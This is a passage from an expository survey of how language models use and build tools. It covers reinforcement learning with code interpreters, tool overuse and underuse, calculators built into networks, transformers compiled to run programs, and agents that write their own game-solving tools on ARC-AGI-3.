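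Because both versions started from the same model, the comparison is good evidence that access to the interpreter caused the difference. It doesn't show that the core model became better at exact calculation. After reinforcement learning, the model's answers were about 40% shorter, which Feng and colleagues attribute to short programs replacing long written calculations. By the end of training, almost 98% of its answers contained code.

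Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, skipped the worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their seven-billion-weight model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than a model given the same kind of training without a tool. The difference is only about four problems, because the test has 30, but the model also did better on four other sets of mathematics problems.

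The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 training steps. In one example, the model solved a problem in words, checked it with a program, found that the results disagreed and corrected its answer. The researchers had not given it any examples of this behaviour.

Li and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point for programs that crashed, but this didn't improve the results. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs that rarely crash but solve less. Allowing a second call per answer raised average accuracy by about two points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Without any calls, a step took 118 seconds.

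Reinforcement learning can also train a model to call tools more often when it calls them too rarely. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on *Countdown*, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's working tool calls rose from less than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose at the same time.

### Too many calls and too few

When training rewards only right answers, a right answer scores the same whether the model called a tool ten times or not at all, so the model has little reason to avoid the extra calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that the number of rounds of tool calls rose by up to 65% during this kind of training.

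Qian and colleagues measured overuse in early 2025. They define it as the share of all questions on which a model uses tools even though it can answer correctly without them. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, overuse was 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for Mistral 7B. They then trained models on solutions that explained why each step did or didn't need a tool. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's calls fell from 3.9 to 0.6 per question, while its accuracy rose from 13% to 23%. But a larger Mistral model lost about six points of accuracy with the same training, so cutting calls doesn't always improve accuracy.

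The overuse rate counts all unnecessary calls equally, regardless of the resources they use or whether they make the answer wrong. To measure the effect of tools on accuracy, Zeng and colleagues divided GSM8K questions into easy and hard ones for each model. A question was easy if the model answered it correctly in at least half of its attempts without tools, and hard otherwise. With tools available, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on its easy questions but rose from 12% to 63% on its hard ones. GPT-5.2 lost about four percentage points on easy questions and gained about six on hard ones.

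Some of the 51-point gain may be due to chance. The researchers seem to have used the same unaided attempts to sort the questions and to set the baseline, so scores on questions that looked hard through bad luck would tend to improve on any retest. But that can hardly explain so large a gain. On average, six leading models made almost as many calls on easy questions (0.53) as on hard ones (0.58), which suggests that difficulty had little influence on the decision to call.

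Other models call tools too rarely. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as necessary if the model got the problem wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The table shows the share of all problems on which each model's calculator use did not match its need.

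| Model | Needed the calculator but didn't call it | Called it without needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% |

An instruction to use tools less would help Qwen3-8B here but make the Llama models worse. Whether a given model calls tools too often or too rarely also depends on the task. On factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B missed more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones.

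Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each network. These could often predict whether the model needed the calculator, even when the model then made the wrong choice about using it. They conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it. This is plausible, but a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses in its decision.

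Wu and colleagues ran each question with and without a tool, then compared the models' choices about when to use it with the best possible choices. In one task, the models had to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, with the option of a web search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Picking the better of the two answers for each question would have given 0.94, but no model could reach that score reliably, because some answers were better only by luck. A Mistral model had clearer room for improvement. It never searched when it had the choice, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

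A model may also call a tool that doesn't exist. Ross and colleagues tested whether models would call a tool, ask for missing information, respond that they couldn't answer, or make up an answer. On questions that came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B 23% of the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the right kind of response cut its rate of such calls from 19% to 1.2% without reducing its ability to make correct calls. A 4-billion-parameter model improved as much on invented tools but became somewhat worse at calling real ones.

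One remedy for overuse is a training reward that favours fewer calls. Zeng and colleagues rewarded efficiency as well as correctness, and cut tool use by 67% in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one without lowering accuracy. An earlier method, OTC-PO, also penalises unnecessary calls. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC-PO's efficiency term when training a model to check scientific claims against charts and other evidence. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose by four to five points on two tests.

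The penalty on tool calls needs a standard for how many are enough. *CARE-PO* (2026) explains that OTC-PO sets this standard at the fewest calls in any of the model's own correct attempts at a problem, so it shifts as the model changes. If every correct attempt uses three calls, the target is three, even if one would be enough. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned where they help.

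Small differences in score between these methods may not mean much. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the random seed, the wording of the general instructions and how the harness passes on earlier messages.

### What agents connect to in practice

Most of this research uses calculators, code interpreters and web search, but developers connect AI systems to a much wider range of tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Developers published these tools between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. About 67% of the tools were for software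 development and other IT work.

Stein divides the tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Reasoning tools include calculators, simulations, and planning and memory aids. They made up 13.4% of the tools but only 3.3% of downloads. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period, largely because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

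Agents may still calculate often. Stein counts code interpreters as action tools, and an agent with an interpreter has little use for a separate calculator. The figures also come from downloads, which don't show how often agents called a tool, and they exclude tools that companies build into their own products. They are better evidence of what developers were trying out than of what agents usually do.

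Mistakes can also be harder to undo with action tools. If the solver returns a rota that gives Ana both Sunday and Monday, the manager can spot the problem and ask for another. But if the agent then emails that rota to the nurses, a correction has to reach all four of them before Sunday night.

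## Calculators and memories built into the network

When a model calls a tool, it sends the problem and receives the answer as text. Engineers can instead build an exact component into the network, which the model uses during a forward pass without writing a call or being paused by the harness. The component takes as input the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the layers compute for each token.

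Researchers have built memories, calculators and even small computers into neural networks. The main obstacle is that the usual training method fails when an exact component sits in the middle of the network.

### Why an exact component blocks training

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how much the output error would change if the weight changed very slightly. To find the gradient for a weight in an early layer, the training software works backwards from the output and multiplies the slopes of the operations in between. If the weight affects the output only through an operation with a slope of zero, its gradient is zero and training doesn't change it.

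Suppose one part of a network reads the digits in a question and passes them to a calculator. The first digit is a 7, but the network gives a probability of 60% to 1 and 40% to 7. The calculator needs a definite digit, so it receives the more probable one, 1, and returns a wrong answer. If a small change to a weight moved the probabilities to 59% and 41%, the calculator would still receive a 1 and return the same wrong answer. The change would be an improvement, but the gradient is zero because the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when the two probabilities cross, and it jumps at that point, so the gradient there is undefined.

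The obstacle is choosing a definite digit before the multiplication. The same problem arises when a network has to choose a definite operation or memory cell. The multiplication itself is not an obstacle, because a product changes smoothly when either number does.

### Memories that a network reads by blending

The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced in 2014, connects a neural network to a table of numbers that serves as its memory. It reads every row of the table at once, some more strongly than others, which avoids the discrete choice an ordinary computer makes when it reads one memory cell at a time.

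At each step, the network produces a list of numbers describing what it is looking for. The machine compares this list with each row and turns the similarities into shares w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. If the rows are M₁, M₂, …, the network receives

r = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …

If three rows hold 2, 5 and 9 and their shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the network reads 5.1. A slightly larger share for the third row would make the result slightly larger, so training has a slope to use. Writing is similar: the machine partly erases and overwrites each row in proportion to its share. Graves and his colleagues could therefore train the whole machine with ordinary gradients, on tasks such as copying and sorting lists.

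The drawback is that the result can be 5.1 instead of 5. Training can push the shares close to 1 and 0, but it doesn't guarantee an exact reading. DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) added ways to find free rows and to retrace the order in which it had written to rows. After training on random networks of connected points, it could answer questions about routes on the London Underground. Today's language models have no separate table like this, but transformer attention blends information from earlier tokens in much the same way.

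### Calculators driven by hidden states

A calculator has to be exact, so blending isn't enough. Dugan, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *OccamLLM*, built an exact one into two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The system does three things at each token:

1. A small network reads the model's hidden states and gives a probability to each of ten operations, including the four basic ones, square roots and sines.
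2. Ordinary software copies the most recent numbers from the text, and the calculator applies the most probable operation to them.
3. Another small network, the switch, outputs a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, the calculator's result goes into the text. Otherwise, the language model's own next token does.

If the text says that someone had 6 apples and picked 7 more, the calculator can insert 13 where the total belongs. The model continues from there, and the switch can bring in the calculator again for a later step.

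No gradient can pass from the answer back through the choice of operation, so the researchers trained this part with REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning. The software draws operations at random, using the probabilities from the small network, and runs each one. An operation f gets a reward R(f) of 1 if its result is right and 0 if it isn't. If p(f) is the probability of f, training reduces

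L = −Σ R(f) log p(f) / Σ R(f),

where both sums run over the operations drawn. This raises the probability of operations that gave the right answer. It needs a slope only for p(f), which the small network computes smoothly, and none for the calculator. One example can still reward the wrong operation. With the numbers 2 and 2, for instance, addition and multiplication both give 4, so the training data has to contain a variety of numbers.

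Dugan and colleagues trained the switch separately, on text labelled to show where the calculator should take over. They left Llama's weights unchanged, so the model could not lose other skills during training.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) puts a calculator after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The calculator runs once, when the user's message ends. A trained input module finds the relevant tokens and gives probabilities for each digit and for the operation. The calculator takes the most probable digits and operation, computes the result on the same GPU as the model, and passes the result's digits to a trained output module. This module changes the hidden states of the tokens that follow, and the remaining layers use those states to write the answer. Learned gates control how much each hidden state changes, and they can stay near zero when a text needs no arithmetic.

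The output part comes after the calculator, so it can learn from the usual gradient, but the input part receives none. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled every training example with the right numbers and operation, and trained the input part directly on those labels. They also gave the output part correct results from the start, so that it could learn while the input part was still making mistakes. This method is simpler than REINFORCE, but it requires the right calculation for each example, whereas Dugan and colleagues' reward requires only the right answer.

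Dietz and Klakow also tried adding a path around the calculator that ordinary gradients could train. The models with this shortcut were less accurate. The researchers suspect that the shortcut learned faster than the calculator's input part but generalised poorly.

The table shows how accurate these systems were with and without a calculator. The Llama 3.1 model in the fourth row had the same training data and the same number of extra weights as the one in the fifth.

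| System | Test | Multiplication | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | Dugan and colleagues: nine operations, with seven-digit whole numbers for the basic four and square roots | 0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o with a code interpreter | Same | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 with a built-in calculator | Same | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training only | Dietz and Klakow: four operations, up to five digits | 22% | 70% |
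| Llama 3.1 8B with a built-in calculator | Same | 99% | 99% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its unaided scores are out of date. Comparing the two versions of Llama 3.1 is more useful because it isolates the effect of the calculator. The remaining 1% of errors presumably come from the trained parts that read the digits in and write them out, since the calculator makes no mistakes with numbers of this size. The network therefore still has to formulate the problem for a built-in module, but it does so in its hidden states rather than in visible text.

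Hidden states are harder to read correctly when people phrase their questions in different ways. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026), in *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, argue that earlier methods were fragile because they read the hidden state of only one token. They replaced the simple reader with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of several tokens.

### Weights that carry out a program

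Another way around the training problem is to work out, by hand or with a program, which weights would make a transformer perform a given calculation. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights, and *ALTA* describes a later one. Both were research tools for understanding transformers. With Tracr, researchers can test methods of analysing networks on a network whose workings they already know. Its makers expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

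*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that can run programs. Its input holds both the program and the memory, and its output goes back in as the next input. It needs only one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction can carry out any computation if it is repeated often enough and has enough memory.

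*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended the design to 22 kinds of instruction and added a compiler for part of the C programming language. Each forward pass carries out one instruction in eight layers. An attention layer compares the number of the next instruction with the position of every column in the input and copies the column that matches. Later layers fetch the numbers the instruction needs, subtract, store the result and work out which instruction comes next. All 22 instructions share the same subtraction layer, so the network adds, for example, by subtracting a negative number.

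The network makes exact decisions with an ordinary component called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others as they are. For any whole number t,

ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

is 1 if t is zero or more, and 0 if t is negative. Turkcan uses six ReLUs to produce each binary digit of a subtraction. The difference between the two ReLUs is flat except between −1 and 0, so gradients would have little to work with here either. Because attention introduces small rounding errors, the last layer resets the stored digits to exact values.

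Turkcan's network passed all 111 of its tests and can run a Sudoku solver. Its default version handles only whole numbers from −128 to 127, and one multiplication takes 24 forward passes. Each pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so the multiplication takes about a quarter of a second.

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta made the larger claim in its *Field Notes* that it had built a computer inside a transformer that can execute "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps". *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) reports that the weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C programs can compile to. The program enters as tokens, and the transformer writes out the result of each instruction as further tokens until the program ends.

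This trace soon becomes very long, and normally a transformer has to compare each new token with every earlier one. Percepta's design makes the search faster by giving each attention head only two numbers per token to compare. To find what the program last stored in memory cell i, the head looks for the token with the highest score, where a token that stored something in cell j scores

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

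The score is highest when j equals i. Because each token amounts to a point on a plane, a geometric method can find the highest score without checking every point, in time that grows only as the logarithm of the trace's length.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary CPU, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. An instruction takes at most five tokens, so this is at least 6,000 instructions a second. The same CPU could run billions a second if it ran the program directly. Percepta has published code that compiles programs into transformer weights. In the personal blog post *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com accepts the central claim after trying to check it.

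These results are good evidence that a transformer can run programs exactly, but not that a language model can now do so. Percepta's network has seven layers and keeps only 36 numbers for each token, far too few for general conversation. Tzamos suggests joining a fast part that runs programs to a slower general model, and leaves open how capable a large model would be if all its attention heads were this small.

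### How built-in and outside modules compare

Built-in calculators are fastest for single calculations. Reasoning models need between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to work out one calculation in writing, according to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025). In tests by Dugan and colleagues, GPT-4o with a code interpreter averaged more than 54 tokens per problem, while their own system could give the result immediately. The saving matters most in tasks with many small calculations, and least when a single program runs for hours. Program-running transformers don't have this advantage, since they need at least one forward pass for every instruction.

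Both kinds of module are so accurate that differences between them are hard to measure. Dugan and colleagues' built-in calculator made no errors on 9,000 problems, and GPT-4o with its interpreter made 3 on 1,800. The gap is probably not due to chance, but it is tiny, and the two systems use different language models as well as different modules.

The calculator did not always help on word problems. The 70-billion-weight version did better on average than GPT-4o, whether or not GPT-4o used its interpreter. But the 8-billion-weight version did worse than plain Llama 3 on two of the test sets, because the switch sometimes turned on the calculator at the wrong moment. This is the same kind of mistake as an unnecessary tool call, except that the model cannot reject the result before it enters the text.

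A code interpreter can do far more than either calculator. Dugan and colleagues' main version performs one operation at a time, so it can't evaluate 3 + 5 + 7 in a single step. They also trained a version that can combine up to three of the basic operations, which was right 99.9% of the time with one operation and 96.1% with three. Dietz and Klakow's calculator handles numbers of up to ten digits, which rules out the 20-digit multiplication. They reply that 99% of the numbers in a standard set of mathematics problems have four digits or fewer, and that a model can still call an outside tool for the rest.

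Outside modules are also easier to replace. An engineer can update a code interpreter or add a constraint solver without changing any weights, and the same interpreter works with any model that can write code. The trained parts around a built-in calculator depend on one model's hidden states, so they must be trained again for a new model. Raising the limit on number length also requires retraining. The program-running transformers are more flexible because they take each new program as input.

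Built-in calculators have a security advantage because they can't run a harmful program that the model happens to write. Dietz and Klakow expect that a model with a calculator from the start of training would also not have to learn to guess at sums and later unlearn the habit, and that it could use exact results as steps in longer reasoning. This is plausible, but they added their calculator to a finished model and did not test the idea.

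The designs also differ in how easily people can inspect a calculation. Tzamos calls tool use opaque because the model hands over a program and gets back only an answer, whereas Percepta's transformer writes out every step. But the harness can save the program, and a programmer can rerun it and examine each step. Built-in calculators leave no such text unless engineers log their inputs. Their numbers and operations are explicit, though, so anyone with access to the network's internal values can read them, which is rarely possible for arithmetic that a network has learned on its own.

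### Why experts in a mixture-of-experts model are different

Many large language models already contain parts called experts, which work differently from built-in modules despite their name. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, for example, have 256 of these blocks each, and eight are chosen for each token.

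These experts start with random weights and are trained together with the router and the rest of the network, so any division of labour comes from training and isn't assigned. Choosing eight experts is a discrete step, but the router also sets how much each chosen expert contributes. That amount changes smoothly, so gradients can reach both the router and the chosen experts.

An expert is an ordinary piece of neural network, and its results are not guaranteed to be exact. DeepSeek-V3 has thousands of experts, but it did badly on the running sums of Sinha and colleagues when it had no chain of thought. Engineers also can't move an expert from one model to another as they could a calculator, because its inputs and outputs are encoded in a way that only the layers trained with it can use. Dugan and colleagues suggest that their system could one day act as a kind of mixture of experts for tools.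 People would then decide what each tool does, and the system would learn only how to choose between them.

### The same calculator inside or outside

The systems built by Dugan and colleagues and by Dietz and Klakow are very similar. Both teams took a finished Llama model, kept its weights fixed and trained small networks to operate an exact calculator from its hidden states. Dugan and colleagues call the calculator a tool and say the model only behaves as if it had "an interior calculator", whereas Dietz and Klakow call it part of the model and count it as an advantage that the model needs no external tools.

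Suppose engineers give two copies of the example model the same multiplication routine. One copy reaches it through a tool call, and the other has it between two layers. Both give the same products, but if we judge just what is inside the network, only the second copy can multiply.

It is hard to find a difference between the two copies that justifies this. The hardware doesn't, because a code interpreter could run on the model's graphics chip without becoming part of the model. Training doesn't either, because the routine learned nothing in either copy. Removability doesn't separate them, since engineers could take the routine out of both and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

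The two copies differ in how the problem reaches the routine, as text in one and as hidden states in the other. This distinction isn't always sharp, because Dugan and colleagues' system uses both. It takes the operation from the hidden states, but ordinary software copies the numbers from the text.

Tzamos thinks it matters whether a model does the computing itself or hands it to a tool. He compares a model that uses tools to people who build aeroplanes but still can't fly themselves. By this standard, Percepta's transformer does compute, because its own weights carry out each step. But it didn't learn to compute, because a compiler produced those weights from an interpreter that people had designed.

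Turkcan also wrote an ordinary program that carries out the same instructions as his transformer, to check its results and to run programs faster. The two gave identical results on every program he tested. If a larger system used the transformer for its arithmetic, an engineer could replace it with the ordinary program. The arithmetic would then be done outside the network instead of inside it, with the same results on the programs he tested.

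## Systems that write their own specialised tools

People chose and designed all the modules described so far. A model that can write programs could make its own module when a task requires one.

Suppose the ward manager needs a new rota every month. The model could formulate the constraints afresh each time. Because the request recurs, it could instead write a program that takes a list of nurses and rules and returns a rota. It would test the program on months for which the manager has already approved a rota, then save it and reuse it. If part of the job were to read handwritten request forms, a simple program would not be enough, but the model could collect examples and train a small neural network to read them.

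Saving a tool changes how errors accumulate. If the model formulates each rota correctly with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. If it writes one program with the same probability of being correct and uses it for all ten, it gets them all right 90% of the time. But a mistake in a saved tool does more harm than a mistake in a single call, because a program that omits the rule about Sunday and Monday will omit it every month.

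### Early proposals

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed advantages that other kinds of mind might have over human ones. People have a visual cortex, which specialises in images, but no comparable part of the brain for computer programs. They have to write programs by abstract reasoning, and Yudkowsky took the fragility of software as a sign of how badly this suits them. An AI could give itself specialised algorithms for programming, which he called a sensory modality for code, and he thought it might then program better than people even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive. He also imagined an AI adding new programs to its own thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search programs that fed into his intuitive view of the board.

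Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that such modules should be worth making because many computing problems with no efficient general solution have special cases that can be solved efficiently, using regularities in those cases. A mind that designed a new module for each kind of task might therefore outperform people in every domain, even without faster hardware. It would benefit most from improving the module that designs the others.

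Sotala's main example is Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a part of the mind for perceiving code. Two programs can compute the same series of numbers, one with a loop and the other with recursion. A codic cortex would recognise them as the same procedure, much as human vision recognises a blue object as blue in yellow or red light.

Both writers were reasoning about minds nobody had built, and mostly about changes inside the mind. Sotala points out that a mind would have to understand its own architecture to know which changes made sense. Today's models avoid most of this difficulty by writing ordinary programs that run beside the network. Writing a rota program requires an understanding of rotas and Python, but not of the model's own weights.

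### The first tool-making language models

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 make tools for the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 received three solved examples of each kind of problem and wrote a Python function to solve problems of that kind. It then turned three more problems into calls to the function and checked the answers. The finished tool included these calls to show GPT-3.5 Turbo how to call the function for new problems.

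The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with and without GPT-4's tools. The last two columns show how many of each model's five attempts produced a function that passed the checks.

| Problem | Without the tool | With the tool | Tools GPT-3.5 Turbo made | Tools GPT-4 made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
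| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0% | 100.0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9% | 100.0% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could use some tools that it couldn't make. Its attempts at harder tools failed mainly because the functions it wrote worked only on the examples it had seen. Error messages helped GPT-4 repair its own mistakes in only two of 60 attempts. A good tool also didn't prevent errors in formulation. On the bracket problems, GPT-4 did worse with its own tool than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, because it sometimes closed brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

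Cai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could tell when it needed a new tool. The model received a mixture of problems and either chose an existing tool or asked for a new one. It chose the right tool 95% of the time, and in a separate test it was right 96% of the time about whether a new one was necessary. These figures probably overstate its ability, since the problems came from only six clearly different kinds. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) adds that every problem of a given kind needed the same tool, which limited the difficulty. The design also required a stronger model or a person to solve the first few problems of each new kind, to provide examples for the tool maker.

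Another 2023 system, CREATOR, wrote a new tool for each problem. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT solved up to 75.5% of CREATOR's 2,000 test problems with hints. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, learned new skills in the form of programs.

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a later agent that takes this further, writing reusable skills and revising its own prompt while it plays *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*. It started without any tools made for either game. Karten reports that it reached the early and middle stages of both about as efficiently as an agent with a hand-built harness.

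### Astra's tools for unfamiliar games

The best current evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no explanation of their rules. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness for such games. The harness records every action and the resulting board, a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, in a text file. The file can grow to more than 300,000 lines, so the model searches it with programs, including Python scripts that it writes and runs in a sandbox. The model then submits a short list of actions, the harness carries them out, and the process repeats.

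*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes how the model Astra played in this harness. Astra made a separate set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, models of how the game worked, search algorithms and planners. In longer games these grew into small software libraries.

In the game tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to handle navigation, then added combat_solver.py for the rules of combat and patrol_solver.py for the patrols' movements. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared Astra's predictions with what had happened on the board. Maze solvers are a standard programming exercise, but Astra had to fit these programs to guards and patrols whose rules the game doesn't state.

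Anthropic's model Fable 5 made a similar check in another game. It wrote a simulator, replayed the recorded actions through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and revised a rule it had got wrong. A check like this uses none of the player's moves, because the results are already recorded.

Fox and colleagues measured how much such programs help, using the older GPT-5.5 with a limit of 500 actions per game. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read files and 27.2% when it could also search them for text. Adding Python raised the score to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. Most of the gain came from letting the model run its own programs.

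Keeping the programs mattered much less. Deleting the model's saved files after every call lowered its score only from 41.2% to 40.7%, well within the margin of error. Perhaps the model could easily rewrite what it needed, or still had some of its earlier code in its input. When the model had no record of past moves, and so relied on its own notes and programs to remember the game, deleting the files lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

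Some of the success that might be credited to the tools also comes from the record. In a game with two blocks that move through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. With the record, it scored 100% in all five runs. Without the record, it averaged 34.2%, although it could still write and run Python.

The models got the idea of writing tools partly from their instructions. PRO-LONG's instructions are only about 30 lines long, but they recommend reading the board with programs and invite the model to save helper functions. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has about 600 lines of instructions that tell the model to write and keep updating a simulator. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, about four points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. WorldModeler played each game only once and also used images, so the gap is weak evidence about the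 value of the longer instructions.

ARC Prize's account is good evidence that Astra can write specialised tools for unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show how much they helped, because it doesn't report Astra's score in PRO-LONG. The tools may have added little, since Astra scored as high as 99.9% in one of ARC Prize's own harnesses. ARC Prize also warns that PRO-LONG results reflect both the model and its tools, and that the people who played the games for comparison had no code interpreter. Astra's training may also have given it an advantage, because it came out about five months after the public games.

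Outside PRO-LONG, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it used the notation to record the order in which to lengthen and shorten several moving parts. A notation can also be a specialised tool, but the core model still has to work out what each step will do, whereas the CPU does that when it runs a simulator.

### Training a specialist instead of programming one

A model can write a program to solve a maze once it has worked out the rules. For tasks such as reading handwriting, nobody can write down good rules, so training a network on examples makes more sense.

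Games sometimes allow either method. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. By 2026, the best coding agents could write and train a similar player for Connect Four within three hours, and when it moved first it often beat a program that plays perfectly. But Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found that players of this type are strong at Connect Four without playing it perfectly. When a system needs certainty, as in the 20-digit multiplication, an ordinary program is the better tool.

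*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can train language models for a particular purpose. Each agent gets a small base model and a target, such as mathematics problems, programming or medical questions. It can write code, gather training data and choose its own method, but it can't train on the test questions or change how the test is run. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions, which the base models' makers had trained to follow instructions. The agents could concentrate on one test at a time, while the official versions have to handle many kinds of request. Agents beat the official versions on some narrow tasks with a clear measure of success.

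Later results are also uneven. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results for Meta-Train, a method that used GLM-5.2 as its agent to train two small models. Its version of Qwen3-4B scored 92% on a test of tool calling, compared with 84% for the official version. Its version of SmolLM3-3B scored 6%, the same as the base model, while the official version scored 67%. Overall, across the seven tests, both scored below the official versions.

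In 2002, Yudkowsky expected that an AI taking part in its own development would at first have to work on small parts with clear measures of performance, and that programmers would have to supply those measures. Programmers can also supply know-how. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents did better on PostTrainBench when given reusable skills based on human experience of planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Some of the resulting models' skill therefore came from people, as it does when an engineer attaches a calculator.

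### If a system could build any specialist it needed

Suppose a core model is mediocre at chess, scheduling and arithmetic but can build an excellent specialist for each. One could argue that the system is general, because generality includes what a system can learn to do, and building a specialist is one way to learn a task. The same argument would apply to any other task, however badly the core model did it alone.

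This is different from claiming that a large enough collection of modules is general, which Yudkowsky rejected. He didn't believe that a separate subsystem for each kind of problem could match the breadth of deliberate reasoning, and he gave Deep Blue as an example of a method that doesn't carry over to other domains. But he thought that some abilities improve many others, including learning and self-improvement. The argument relies on an ability of that kind, the system's skill at making specialists.

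The core model therefore has to be good at understanding unfamiliar problems and turning them into programs or training data, which already requires considerable breadth. GPT-3.5 Turbo made a working tool for sorting words, but never made one for finding a meeting time. It could not solve this by building a better tool maker, because a tool maker is harder to build than a scheduling tool.

The system also has to recognise that it needs a specialised tool. This is fairly easy in the games, because a wrong move shows up on the next board, but the model gets no such signal when a manager accepts a poor rota. The small models Cheng and colleagues tested often failed to call an available calculator when they needed it. A system that has to build the calculator first has more chances to overlook the need.

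Next, it needs a specification or data. Every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game adds to the record, and the player is free to experiment. A hospital can't experiment as freely with its nurses' rotas. The manager may also want the rota to be fair but be unable to say in advance what counts as fair, and a solver can't take fairness into account until someone turns it into a rule.

Some tasks don't divide neatly into parts that a specialist could take over. Yudkowsky argues that a mental subsystem usually contributes to many abilities, and that each ability draws on many subsystems. If a nurse asks to swap a shift, the model may have to consider her tone, a recent illness and the staffing on the ward together. It could build a program to check the staffing, but the core model would have to judge the rest.

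Even with a clear specification, the system has to find out whether its tool works. The chances of passing independent tests multiply, so a tool that is wrong 10% of the time passes three tests 73% of the time. It takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%. The rota program without the rule about Sunday and Monday would pass three tests 62% of the time if each test produced one of its 984 possible rotas at random. Passing three tests is therefore weak evidence that a tool is reliable. The tools of Cai and colleagues had passed three tests, and most of them then did well on 240 new problems.

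The record of a game provides hundreds of tests, but they cover only what has already happened. A simulator can match every recorded board and still be wrong about a patrol that turns around in a corridor the player hasn't yet seen. Outside games, the system may also need an independent source of correct answers, because tests the model writes itself can share the tool's mistakes.

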